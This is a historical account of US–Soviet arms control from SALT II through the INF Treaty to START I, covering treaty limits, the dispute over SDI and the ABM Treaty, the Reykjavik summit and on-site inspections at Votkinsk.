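| All missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,250 | 2,504 | 2,283 |
| MIRVed launchers plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 752 | 1,049 |
| MIRVed launchers, land and sea | 1,200 | 752 | 1,046 |
| MIRVed ICBM launchers | 820 | 608 | 550 |

Only the first ceiling required either country to dismantle weapons. The Soviet Union would have had to dismantle 104 within months of the treaty taking effect and another 150 by the end of 1981, while the United States was only 33 over the 1981 limit.

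The other three limits left Moscow room to grow. If it wanted as many MIRVed missiles on land as possible, it could put them in 212 more of its existing silos, for a total of 820. That would leave 380 MIRVed launchers for submarines, 236 more than it had. Only bombers with long-range cruise missiles could fill the last 120 places under the 1,320 ceiling, and the remaining 930 weapons would have to be ordinary bombers and missiles without MIRVs. Moscow would then have to give up a MIRVed missile on land to add a 381st at sea.

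If 308 of the 820 silos held SS-18s with ten warheads each and the other 512 held SS-19s with six, the missiles would carry 6,152 warheads, about twice as many as Soviet MIRVed ICBMs carried in 1979.

### Counting by type

Since satellites could not count the warheads in a silo, the negotiators based the counting rule on flight tests. Once a country had tested a type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed. This included the launchers for about 30 Soviet SS-18s that each carried a single very large warhead. Moscow also agreed to count every silo as MIRVed at two missile fields in Ukraine, where older SS-11s stood in silos much like those of the SS-19. The rule overstated the number of MIRVed missiles, but neither side had to let inspectors look inside its missiles.

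The treaty also limited the number of warheads on each missile. An existing type of ICBM could carry no more than it had already carried in a test, which was four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven but promised to deploy it with no more than three. The limit was ten for new ICBMs and fourteen for submarine missiles. In tests, a missile limited to ten warheads could not perform the maneuver for releasing an eleventh, even if it released nothing.

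Each country could also test and deploy one new type of light ICBM. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing ones by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight, or if it had a different number of stages or kind of fuel. The treaty finally defined a heavy missile, but it set the threshold at the SS-19, which therefore counted as light. It also closed the loophole in the 1972 limit on silos. A silo's volume could now grow by no more than 32 percent, the same growth as from a 15 percent increase in diameter alone (1.15² ≈ 1.32).

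### Backfire, cruise missiles and telemetry

The ceilings did not cover the Backfire. Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that it was a medium-range bomber, and that the Soviet Union would not give it the range to strike the United States, even by refueling it in flight, and would not build it any faster. He confirmed a limit of 30 a year. At that rate the Soviet Union could build almost 200 more before the treaty expired at the end of 1985, more than all the heavy bombers it had declared.

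The treaty counted the bombers that carried cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometers, but not the missiles themselves. Each bomber of an existing type could carry up to 20, so 120 bombers with 2,400 nuclear cruise missiles counted as only 120 toward the treaty's limits. A separate protocol barred both sides from deploying such missiles on land or at sea, and from deploying mobile ICBMs, until the end of 1981, which postponed the disputes over both for two and a half years.

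The rule on telemetry caused more trouble than either. A missile on a test flight radios data about its performance to its designers, and the United States intercepted these signals to estimate throw-weight and other characteristics. Without them, it was hard to tell whether a missile differed from an older one by 4 percent or 8. The treaty let each side encrypt its telemetry except "whenever such denial impedes verification", but it did not specify which data the other side needed or who would decide. To complain effectively, Washington would have had to explain which signals it relied on, and so reveal what it could intercept. Moscow could always reply that the encrypted data had nothing to do with the treaty.

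### The window of vulnerability

Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, led the opposition to the treaty. Carter had not given him a job, and he worked instead through the Committee on the Present Danger, a bipartisan group of former officials who warned of a Soviet drive for superiority. In 1976 he had sat on Team B, a panel of outsiders whom the CIA's director invited to reassess the intelligence on Soviet forces. The panel concluded that the intelligence agencies had greatly underestimated the Soviet threat.

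*The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*, sets out an argument that Carter's staff named after Paul Nitze. In it, Soviet missiles destroy most American silos but spare the cities. The president still has submarines and bombers, but they are better suited to attacking cities than silos. If he attacks Soviet cities, the Soviet Union will destroy American cities with the missiles it has kept back, so he gives in. Nitze did not expect such an attack. He thought that both governments would know how it would end, and that Moscow would therefore take more risks everywhere else. Many Americans called the years before the United States could deploy new missiles a "window of vulnerability".

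Nitze told the Senate that the treaty's equality was nominal. Both sides could have 820 MIRVed ICBMs, but the next American one, the MX, would not be ready before the treaty expired, so the United States would stay at 550. It would also have nothing to match the SS-18. He dismissed the cap of ten warheads on that missile because he doubted that the Soviets would have loaded more by 1985 anyway. His main worry, as in 1972, was that an agreement would weaken support in Congress for new weapons.

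Defense Secretary Harold Brown replied that casualty estimates for such a war were too uncertain to support fine distinctions between catastrophic outcomes. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, called Nitze's scenarios "highly implausible" but agreed that the Minuteman force was becoming vulnerable. Robert Jervis pointed out that the side with more missiles left would gain from them only if the war stayed confined to military targets and its own cities were still standing. The weakest point in Nitze's case is that a Soviet leader would have had to risk his country's survival on an American president's restraint after thousands of nuclear explosions on American soil.

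Senators could not easily judge any of this, because the war plans were secret even from them. *H-Diplo Roundtable XX-20 on Matthew J. Ambrose. The Control Agenda* (Kaufman, Granieri and colleagues, 2019) discusses how presidents had run the talks in such secrecy that Ford and Carter struggled to explain them to the public.

At the end of August 1979, Frank Church, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, announced that a Soviet combat brigade was in Cuba. The brigade had no bearing on strategic weapons, and Soviet troops had been on the island since 1962, but the dispute delayed the treaty for weeks. The committee approved the treaty in November by nine votes to six. In late December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate. The full Senate never voted. Reagan later said that the treaty had been heading for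 defeat, which is plausible because it needed a two-thirds majority.

### What the Soviet archives show

In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) tested the argument against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defense industry. American intelligence estimated that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s had a CEP of 220 to 280 meters. In Soviet flight tests, the CEP was about 400 meters, and Soviet planners assumed 350 to 430 meters.

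By the silo formula given earlier, two half-megaton warheads with a CEP of 250 meters have about an 85 percent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo. At 370 meters, the figure in Kataev's papers for the improved SS-18, the chance falls to about 57 percent. For the first SS-19s, which had smaller warheads and a CEP of 650 meters, it is about 21 percent. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had reported a decade earlier.

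These figures come largely from one man's papers, and their most likely error is that they understate how far the warheads would have missed in a real attack. The test range was about 6,300 kilometers long, while an attack would have had to cover 8,000 to 9,000, and the misses would probably have grown with distance. *The Nitze Scenario* still holds that the SS-18 gave Moscow a first-strike capability, but the test results contradict this, and larger misses would strengthen the case against it.

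Podvig is also confident that Moscow was not seeking such a capability. He points to its spending on harder silos, mobile missiles and early warning, and to its decision not to deploy a guided warhead that would have been far more accurate. Intentions, however, are harder to establish than missile accuracy. In 1985 two-fifths of Soviet silos were still too soft to survive a nearby explosion, which gave Soviet commanders a reason to fire early in a crisis. In interviews described in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former Soviet officials recalled seeing that American silos were lightly protected and close together, and concluding that the missiles inside must be meant for a first strike.

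### Keeping to a treaty that was not in force

Carter and Brezhnev each said he would respect the treaty if the other did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Both countries also had a legal duty at first, because customary international law restrains a country that has signed a treaty and may still ratify it. *Memorandum From Robert Linhard and Sven Kraemer* explains that this duty ended in 1981, when the Reagan administration told Moscow it would not ratify the treaty. In 1982 Reagan nevertheless promised not to undercut either SALT agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

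In 1985, Kelley advised in *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Kelley)* that keeping the promise to observe the SALT II limits would have little effect on American weapons programs for another two or three years. Secretary of State George Shultz thought the Soviet Union would gain more if both sides abandoned the limits, because its production lines were open. Congress and the allies wanted the limits kept. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger disagreed, complaining that the Soviet Union could add 7,000 warheads without exceeding them.

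By June 1985 the Soviet Union had dismantled 755 strategic systems and the United States 294, according to minutes published by the State Department. Reagan asked how he was supposed to explain that. General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered that the Americans had adopted MIRVs first, so the Soviets were still removing old single-warhead missiles to make room for new ones.

As the United States deployed Trident submarines, which carried 24 MIRVed missiles each, it too had to retire older launchers to stay within the treaty's limit. With 550 Minuteman IIIs, 31 older submarines of 16 missiles each and seven Tridents, it would have had 1,214 MIRVed launchers. Reagan retired one old submarine in 1985, bringing the total down to 1,198. The eighth Trident would have raised it to 1,222.

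By then the administration had a long list of complaints. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 173* accuses Moscow of encrypting telemetry, testing a second new ICBM, the SS-25, and probably deploying the banned SS-16. Moscow maintained that the SS-25 was a permitted update of the old SS-13. Checking that claim meant applying the 5 percent rule, which required telemetry. US officials disagreed about whether the Soviets had exceeded the numerical limits. In the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Planning Group Meeting*, from early 1986, a State Department official says they had not, while Kenneth Adelman, the arms control director, says they were over by about two submarines' worth, or about 32 launchers out of 2,500.

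On 27 May 1986, Reagan announced in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1986) that the SALT limits would no longer govern American forces. He retired two more old submarines anyway, because refueling them was not worth the money. That left 1,190 MIRVed launchers and room under the limits for 130 bombers with cruise missiles. The United States exceeded the limits on 28 November, when the Air Force finished converting the 131st bomber. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* estimated that staying within the limits would require the United States to give up at least 1,320 MIRVed warheads by 1991.

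The Soviet Union did not follow the United States in exceeding the treaty's limits. In Podvig's table, the Soviet ICBM types that counted as MIRVed under the treaty add up to 818 launchers in each year from 1984 to 1986, two below the ceiling of 820. The total was 811 in 1987 and 744 in 1990. Podvig attributes the size of the force mainly to domestic causes, and Soviet plans from around 1970 did call for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads, close to what 820 launchers could hold. Still, staying two below the limit for three years looks deliberate, even if the negotiators had chosen the limit to fit the plan.

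The two sides therefore observed the unratified treaty where it capped their forces at levels they could accept, but this restraint did not produce the treaty's one real reduction, to 2,250 launchers and bombers. That cut depended on entry into force, and the Soviet Union, which had declared 2,504 in 1979, still had about that many in 1986.

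## The INF Treaty and the dispute over space-based defense, 1979–1991

SALT II did not cover the Soviet missiles that most worried Western Europe. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was replacing its old SS-4s and SS-5s with the SS-20, a mobile missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometers. The SS-20 carried three separately aimed warheads, while the older missiles carried one each, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. It could reach all of Western Europe and most of Asia but very little of the United States, so it did not count as strategic. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles of roughly this range and to let each other's inspectors watch. A year earlier they had come close to a far larger agreement, but failed to reach it because they disagreed over a missile defense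 that did not yet exist.

### Missiles for Europe

Some European leaders feared that strategic parity had made them less safe. If each superpower's strategic arsenal deterred the other, Moscow might doubt that an American president would risk New York to save Hamburg. In late 1979 the NATO governments responded with the dual-track decision. The United States would offer talks on intermediate-range missiles and, from December 1983, deploy 572 single-warhead missiles of its own in Western Europe: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. The Soviet Union at first refused to talk unless NATO revoked the decision, but dropped that condition in July 1980.

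On 18 November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned missile deployments if the Soviet Union dismantled every SS-20, SS-4 and SS-5. The offer was popular but lopsided, since the United States had not yet deployed anything. Moscow proposed a ceiling of 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft for each side, with British and French weapons counting toward the Western total. That would have left little room for new American missiles, and Washington refused to bargain over its allies' forces.

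In July 1982 the two chief negotiators tried to break the deadlock on their own. Paul Nitze, who had led the campaign against SALT II, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a package during a walk in the Jura mountains near Geneva. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. A Soviet launcher held one SS-20 with three warheads and an American one held four cruise missiles, so the Soviet Union would have 225 warheads there and the United States 300. The Americans would give up the Pershing II, and the Soviets would freeze their SS-20s in Asia at 90.

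Officials in Washington objected to giving up their only fast missile while the Soviets kept theirs. Moscow rejected the package too, so Reagan's support would probably not have saved it. On 22 November 1983 the West German parliament approved the deployments. The next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on these missiles, and none were held in 1984.

### A shield in space

By then the two governments were also arguing over missile defense. In March 1983 Reagan had asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The result was the Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI, a research program that its critics called Star Wars. Its most ambitious designs put interceptors or lasers in orbit, where they could attack a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released its warheads.

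In February 1985 Nitze, by then an adviser to Reagan, set three conditions for any such system. It had to work, it had to survive an attack on itself, and expanding it had to cost less than adding the missiles to overcome it. A defense that could not survive an attack would make a crisis more dangerous, because the enemy would have a reason to shoot down the satellites early. If expanding the defense cost more than adding missiles, it would set off the arms race that McNamara had predicted in the 1960s.

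The cost condition is harder to meet in space than on the ground because satellites move, so only a fraction *f* of them is within range of the Soviet missile fields at any moment. If destroying one more Soviet missile takes *n* interceptors, the defender must put *n/f* into orbit to have enough in range. The defense meets the condition only if *nd/f* is less than *w*, where *d* is the cost of an interceptor, including its share of the satellite, and *w* is the cost of the missile. If one satellite in ten is in range and each missile takes one interceptor, an interceptor has to cost less than a tenth as much as the missile it destroys. But hitting an SS-18 before it released its warheads would destroy all ten of them.

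### What had the ABM Treaty banned?

In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced that Article V of the 1972 ABM Treaty, which banned developing and testing space-based defenses, did not apply to systems using new physical principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, supplied the argument. The treaty defines an ABM system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, and Sofaer took this to mean that Article V covered only those technologies. In his reading, lasers and other new technologies came only under Agreed Statement D, which restricted deployment but did not mention testing.

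Gerard Smith, Raymond Garthoff and the delegation's lawyer, John Rhinelander, who had helped negotiate the ABM Treaty, disagreed with Sofaer. They argued that the word "currently" showed that the treaty's list of components was only illustrative. In their view, any system for stopping strategic missiles was an ABM system, so Article V banned all such systems in space. They read Agreed Statement D as an extra restriction on exotic systems fixed on land, the only exotic systems a country could develop. On Sofaer's reading, the negotiators would have banned testing a 1972 interceptor in orbit but allowed testing a laser there.

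Some evidence supported Sofaer. Soviet negotiators had resisted a ban on unknown technologies, and Nitze, who had also been on the delegation, came to support the broader reading. But Nixon's officials had told the Senate in 1972 that the ban covered such technologies, and Senator Sam Nunn, who reviewed the classified negotiating record in 1987, concluded that it did not support the change. Reagan also weakened the legal case by defending the change on practical grounds. The National Security Archive quotes him as telling reporters that as SDI progressed, the narrow interpretation "could interfere with and set us back". The administration said the broader reading was correct but that it would follow the narrow one for the time being. The Clinton administration later officially restored the narrow reading.

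The Soviet Union, meanwhile, was clearly violating the ABM Treaty. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the border and face outward, but this one was hundreds of kilometers inland and faced northeast across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it was a violation, and the Soviet Union dismantled it. It was probably an early-warning radar, built inland because building in the Arctic would have cost more, and would have been of little use as the start of a national missile defense. Still, the Soviet government had defended it for six years while demanding that the United States strictly observe the treaty.

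### Reykjavik, October 1986

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, the month that talks resumed in Geneva on medium-range missiles, strategic arms and space weapons together. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The director of the American arms control agency considered the proposal "largely propaganda", according to documents published by the National Security Archive. That autumn Gorbachev asked Reagan for a quick meeting, and they met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October.

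The Americans expected little from the Reykjavik summit. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) reproduces a White House memorandum of 4 October predicting that Gorbachev would have to be coaxed into saying what he wanted. That same day, he told his staff to prepare a position with "breakthrough potential". By the last afternoon of the summit, the two sides were exchanging drafts that would have ended the strategic arms race within ten years. Both drafts barred withdrawal from the ABM Treaty during that time.

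| | Final American text | Soviet text |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | Halve strategic offensive arms | Halve strategic offensive arms |
| Years 6–10 | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles | Eliminate all strategic offensive arms, bombers included |
| Defenses, years 1–10 | Research, development and testing "permitted by the ABM Treaty" | No testing of space components outside laboratories |
| After year 10 | Either side may deploy defenses unless both agree otherwise | Negotiate a mutually acceptable solution |

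The difference over bombers favored the United States, but the two sides nearly set it aside in conversation. The American minutes, the U.S. State Department's *Cold War* (1986), record Reagan saying that it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev answered that they could do that, and Secretary of State George Shultz said, "Let's do it."

Gorbachev then returned to the word "laboratory," which was missing from the American draft, and asked whether the omission was deliberate. Reagan said it was. Gorbachev's worry makes sense because a defense would matter more as arsenals shrank over the ten years. A defense that could stop 500 warheads would hardly matter against an attack by 6,000, but it would halve an attack by 1,000. If the United States spent those years testing in space, it would be ready to deploy just as the Soviet Union ran out of missiles. Gorbachev said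 that people would call him a fool if he went home with such an agreement.

Reagan replied that with the missiles gone, a defense would have nothing left to threaten, and that he wanted it only as insurance, like keeping gas masks after a ban on poison gas. "I've heard all about gas masks and maniacs, probably ten times already," Gorbachev says in the Soviet version, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986). Reagan also said that he had promised Americans he would not give up SDI, and that his own supporters were already attacking him. He asked Gorbachev to give way as a personal favor. Gorbachev said that he would have understood a favor about grain purchases, but that this was a matter of principle. He said he would sign in two minutes if Reagan accepted a ban on tests in space.

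The U.S. and Soviet records agree closely but end differently. The U.S. State Department minutes finish with Gorbachev sending his regards to Nancy Reagan, while in the Soviet transcript Reagan tells him, "I think you didn't want to achieve an agreement anyway."

Reagan protested that they were losing everything over one word, but that word reflected the previous year's dispute over what the ABM Treaty allowed. On space-based components, Gorbachev's text came close to what American officials had told the Senate in 1972, when Smith testified that the ban on development began at field testing. Under Reagan's phrase, "permitted by the ABM Treaty", the limits would depend on how his lawyers now interpreted the treaty.

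The word "laboratory" may have mattered less than Reagan or Gorbachev thought. On 30 October the Soviet leadership discussed allowing tests in the air and at ranges on the ground, though still not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton read this as largely accepting Reagan's formula. That seems too strong, since it still excluded the tests in space that Gorbachev had refused at Reykjavik. But his scientists had told him that decoys and extra warheads could defeat a space defense cheaply, so it is odd that he let the summit fail over one. "'Star Wars' Plan Stirs Soviet Fears of U.S. Arms Superiority," in the *Los Angeles Times*, quoted Alton Frye of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying at the time that "any simple explanation is inadequate."

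If they had signed, the agreement could still have failed in Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff soon warned that giving up ballistic missiles would require large increases in spending on conventional forces.

### Down to zero

At Reykjavik, the two sides had agreed to limit medium-range missiles to 100 warheads each, none of them in Europe, and Moscow had accepted on-site inspection in principle. But Gorbachev had made all this conditional on limits on SDI. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, just back from internal exile, publicly urged him to drop that condition, and on 28 February the Soviet Union announced that it would sign a separate agreement on medium-range missiles.

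In April 1987 Gorbachev suggested eliminating shorter-range missiles as well, and in July he dropped the plan to let each side keep 100 warheads outside Europe. The last obstacle was West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles, which carried American warheads. Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them if the treaty went ahead. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December.

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes that the ban covered both nuclear and conventional missiles, but not those on ships or aircraft. Neither country could produce or flight-test the banned missiles. Both had eighteen months to destroy those with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometers and three years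 to destroy the rest. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019.

By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 1,846 of these were Soviet, which leaves 846 for the United States. Of the Soviet missiles, 654 were SS-20s with three warheads each, and the rest carried one. Together they could have delivered about 3,150 warheads, nearly four times as many as the American missiles. The treaty did not require either side to destroy the warheads, which could be refitted to weapons it did not cover, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

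### Why did Moscow accept?

This was close to the offer the Soviet Union had dismissed in 1981, and the American deployments are the obvious explanation for the change. By November 1987 the United States had 429 missiles deployed in Europe, against 470 Soviet missiles of the same class, so Moscow could now get American missiles removed in return for giving up its SS-20s. The Pershing II could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes, and Gorbachev later compared it to a pistol held to his country's head.

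Yet when the deployments began in 1983, Moscow first responded by leaving the talks. The deployments also cannot explain why Gorbachev gave up the shorter-range missiles, of which the Soviet Union had 387 deployed and the United States had none. These included the new SS-23, which Soviet generals insisted did not have the range to fall under the treaty.

Gorbachev's own ideas explain these concessions better. In September 1986 he told the Politburo that negotiations would make no progress unless the Soviet position took American security interests into account. Before Reykjavik he was already willing to go further than any previous Soviet leader, by making concessions on medium-range missiles and no longer counting British and French weapons.

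Economic strain is a weaker explanation for the INF Treaty than it sounds. Medium-range missiles were a small part of Soviet military spending, and destroying them under inspection cost money. The strain mattered mostly because it gave Gorbachev a reason to want calmer relations with Washington and lower military spending overall. Some Americans credit SDI with adding to that strain. Gerold Yonas, the program's first chief scientist, takes a modest version of this view. *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* (Yonas and Gibson, 2016) describes him as feeling that SDI played "some role" in ending the Cold War, though it never produced a true Star Wars system. The dispute over SDI delayed the INF Treaty until Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits on the program.

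In the autumn of 1983, hundreds of thousands of people marched against the new missiles in Western European capitals. The protests failed to stop the deployments and may have encouraged Moscow to hold out in the hope that they would. But the protest movement had also pushed NATO governments to offer talks, and had made zero intermediate-range missiles a popular goal that Reagan could hardly abandon when Gorbachev accepted it.

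The INF Treaty seems to have required both the American missiles, which gave Moscow a reason to trade, and Gorbachev's decision to accept terms that his predecessors would probably have refused.

### Inspectors at the gate

The United States had been proposing on-site inspection for more than thirty years. The nearest precedent was a 1986 agreement, signed by 35 countries in Stockholm, that let small teams observe large military exercises in Europe. The United States made one inspection under it in 1987. Under the INF Treaty, the two sides could make more than 340 in the first year, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the agency the Pentagon set up for the inspections. The agency expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

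Verification began with data. Each country listed every missile and launcher it had and where it kept them, down to the coordinates of each base and a diagram of its boundaries. It updated the list every six months through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The inspections then tested the list:

- *Baseline inspections*, in July and August 1988, compared the declared numbers with what was on the ground. They covered 130 Soviet and 31 American sites, including bases in allied countries.
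- *Elimination and closeout inspections* confirmed that each side had destroyed its missiles and emptied its bases.
- *Short-notice inspections* checked that the missiles had not come back. Each side could make 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all.
- *Permanent monitoring* put up to 30 inspectors outside one factory in each country for as long as 13 years.

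For a short-notice inspection, a team of up to ten people flew to an agreed airport and only then named the site. The hosts had nine hours to get them there. The inspectors could post people at the exits and look inside any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned missile, but they normally had to finish within 24 hours. Under the inspection protocol reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, only an escort could take photographs, using the inspectors' instant camera at their request, and each side kept a print.

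These inspection rights applied only to listed sites. The United States had at first wanted the right to inspect anywhere, but backed away in 1987, when the Soviet Union seemed ready to agree, because American officials did not want Soviet inspectors at their own secret sites. The total ban partly made up for this, because a single SS-20 found anywhere after the deadline would prove a violation. If each side had kept 100 warheads, an SS-20 seen outside a declared base might have been legal. The list also proved incomplete in 1990, when it emerged that the Soviet Union had supplied SS-23s to East Germany and other allies before the signing and had not mentioned them in the negotiations.

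The hardest technical problem came from a missile that the treaty allowed, the SS-25, a mobile ICBM with one warhead and a range of 10,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union assembled it at Votkinsk, near the Urals, in the same plant that had made the SS-20. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars, so a stage declared as part of an SS-25 might belong to a banned SS-20. Inspectors had to tell the two apart while they were sealed in their canisters. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

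American inspectors at Votkinsk watched the plant's gate around the clock and patrolled its fence, but could not go inside. They could weigh and measure any vehicle large enough to hold an SS-20, and X-ray any canister that the Soviets said contained a missile. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and have it opened. If 80 missiles left the plant in a year, eight random openings would have only a 10 percent chance of catching one hidden SS-20, but a 67 percent chance of finding at least one of ten. The openings alone could deter the Soviets from building a secret stockpile, but to deter them from hiding a single SS-20, the inspectors needed to X-ray every missile.

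The X-ray machine, CargoScan, led to the worst dispute of the treaty's first years. On 1 March 1990 the Soviets brought out a missile in a railcar but would not let the Americans scan it, because the Soviets had not yet agreed that the machine was ready for use. The Americans guarded the railcar until 9 March, when plant officials announced they were taking it away. The American commander then used his right to have the canister opened. Two more missiles left that day without a scan, and the Americans had only outside measurements of them. Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze, both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, and they settled on new procedures by the end of the month, according to another chapter of the history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

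The same confusion could arise at military bases, because the Soviets were converting some SS-20 bases for the SS-25. Inspectors there counted the neutrons coming through the canister wall, since three warheads give off a different pattern from one. An American team had measured both missiles in 1989 to get a standard for comparison. If a later reading differed from it by more than 50 percent, the Soviets had to open the canister, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. Inspectors could also have one canister opened at random, whatever the readings. The treaty also let either side ask the other, up to six times a year, to open the roofs at a mobile ICBM base and bring the missiles into view of satellites. The other side had six hours to comply.

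The United States made no missile that resembled a banned one, but for reciprocity it let Soviet inspectors monitor a plant at Magna, Utah, that had once made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The inspectors arrived on 2 July 1988, the same day the first Americans reached Votkinsk.

### The Senate's condition

The Senate approved the INF Treaty on 27 May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. The dispute over the ABM Treaty had made senators wary that a later administration might reinterpret the text. Before the vote, they wanted it on record that the ban covered missiles carrying weapons based on future as well as existing technologies, and the two governments confirmed this in an exchange of notes on 12 May.

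The Senate also attached a condition requiring the United States to interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it when the Senate gave its consent, based on the text and on what administration officials had told senators. No president could adopt a different meaning without the Senate's agreement. Reagan ratified the treaty in Moscow on 1 June. Nine days later he wrote to the Senate that he did not accept that such a condition could change his constitutional powers.

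## START I and START II, 1982–2000

The SALT agreements mainly limited launchers, and both countries kept adding warheads to the missiles they were allowed. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, also limited warheads and required both countries to scrap a large part of their arsenals. The Reagan administration had signaled the change in 1981 by renaming the talks, as the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume XI, START I* recounts.

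### From Eureka to Wyoming

Reagan set out his terms on 9 May 1982 at Eureka College in Illinois, and American negotiators took them to Geneva in June. Each side would have 850 ballistic missiles, at most 110 of them heavy, with 5,000 warheads, at most 2,500 of them on ICBMs. Limits on bombers would wait for a second phase. These figures are from the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) Chronology*.

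These limits would have restricted the Soviet Union much more than the United States. In 1980 the Soviet Union had about 75 percent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs, compared with 24 percent for the United States, according to American estimates cited in *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), an archival history of the talks. American ICBMs carried about 2,150 warheads, so they were already under the proposed limit. Reagan's advisers were also thinking about voters, because a movement to freeze nuclear weapons was growing. Secretary of State Alexander Haig wanted a proposal that would "reverse the momentum of the peace movement".

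The Soviet reply was just as one-sided. Moscow proposed a limit of 1,800 delivery vehicles, a ban on cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometers and a tight limit on new missile submarines. These terms would have stopped several of the American programs that most worried the Soviets.

The Soviet delegation left the talks in late 1983, when American missiles arrived in Europe, and returned in March 1985. At Reykjavik in October 1986 the two sides agreed on limits of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, and they kept those numbers after the summit failed. Gorbachev also agreed to halve the Soviet force of 308 SS-18 missiles. The Americans wanted further limits on particular kinds of missile. An internal Soviet analysis said these would mean "a complete and expensive destruction of the structure of our strategic forces" and leave American forces unchanged. Admiral William Crowe,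 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan much the same: "We want to affect their force structure."

By December 1987 the two sides had agreed on the main numerical limits, but the treaty took another three and a half years to complete. One reason was that Moscow still insisted on limits on SDI, though its demands had shrunk since 1985, when it wanted a complete ban on space weapons. In May 1986 it offered to accept a promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for 15 to 20 years, and at Reykjavik it reduced that to ten. In 1987 it suggested agreeing on a list of devices that neither side would put in space.

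In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that they should "set aside, for the time being" their argument about space weapons. Shevardnadze delivered the letter and, at a meeting in Wyoming, told the Americans that a START treaty no longer had to wait for an agreement on defenses. The Soviet Union got no new limits on SDI in return, but it stated unilaterally that it might leave START if the United States left the ABM Treaty.

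Shevardnadze also made a concession on sea-launched cruise missiles, although Gorbachev had threatened in 1987 that without limits on them "there won't be a treaty". Each country promised outside the treaty to deploy no more than 880 nuclear-armed ones, with no inspections. The United States dropped its proposal to ban mobile ICBMs, provided that Congress funded American ones.

*Negotiating Primacy* argues that the result was a victory for the American idea of strategic stability, which treated big Soviet missiles as the danger and played down accurate American ones. The record of concessions and Crowe's remark support this. It is less clear that the treaty made a first strike more tempting. The SS-18s the Soviet Union gave up were attractive targets as well as threatening weapons, and the mobile missiles it kept were the land-based missiles most likely to survive an attack. American officials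 had privately opposed the mobile missiles partly because the United States had "no ability to effectively target" them.

### What START I limited

Bush and Gorbachev signed START I in Moscow on 31 July 1991. The treaty set equal limits for both sides, which tightened in three steps after it took effect (Equipo Nizkor, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*).

| Limit on each side | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
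|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 2,100 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Counted warheads | 9,150 | 7,950 | 6,000 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 8,050 | 6,750 | 4,900 |
| Warheads on heavy ICBMs | – | – | 1,540 |
| Warheads on mobile ICBMs | – | – | 1,100 |
| Throw-weight of all ballistic missiles | – | – | 3,600 metric tons |

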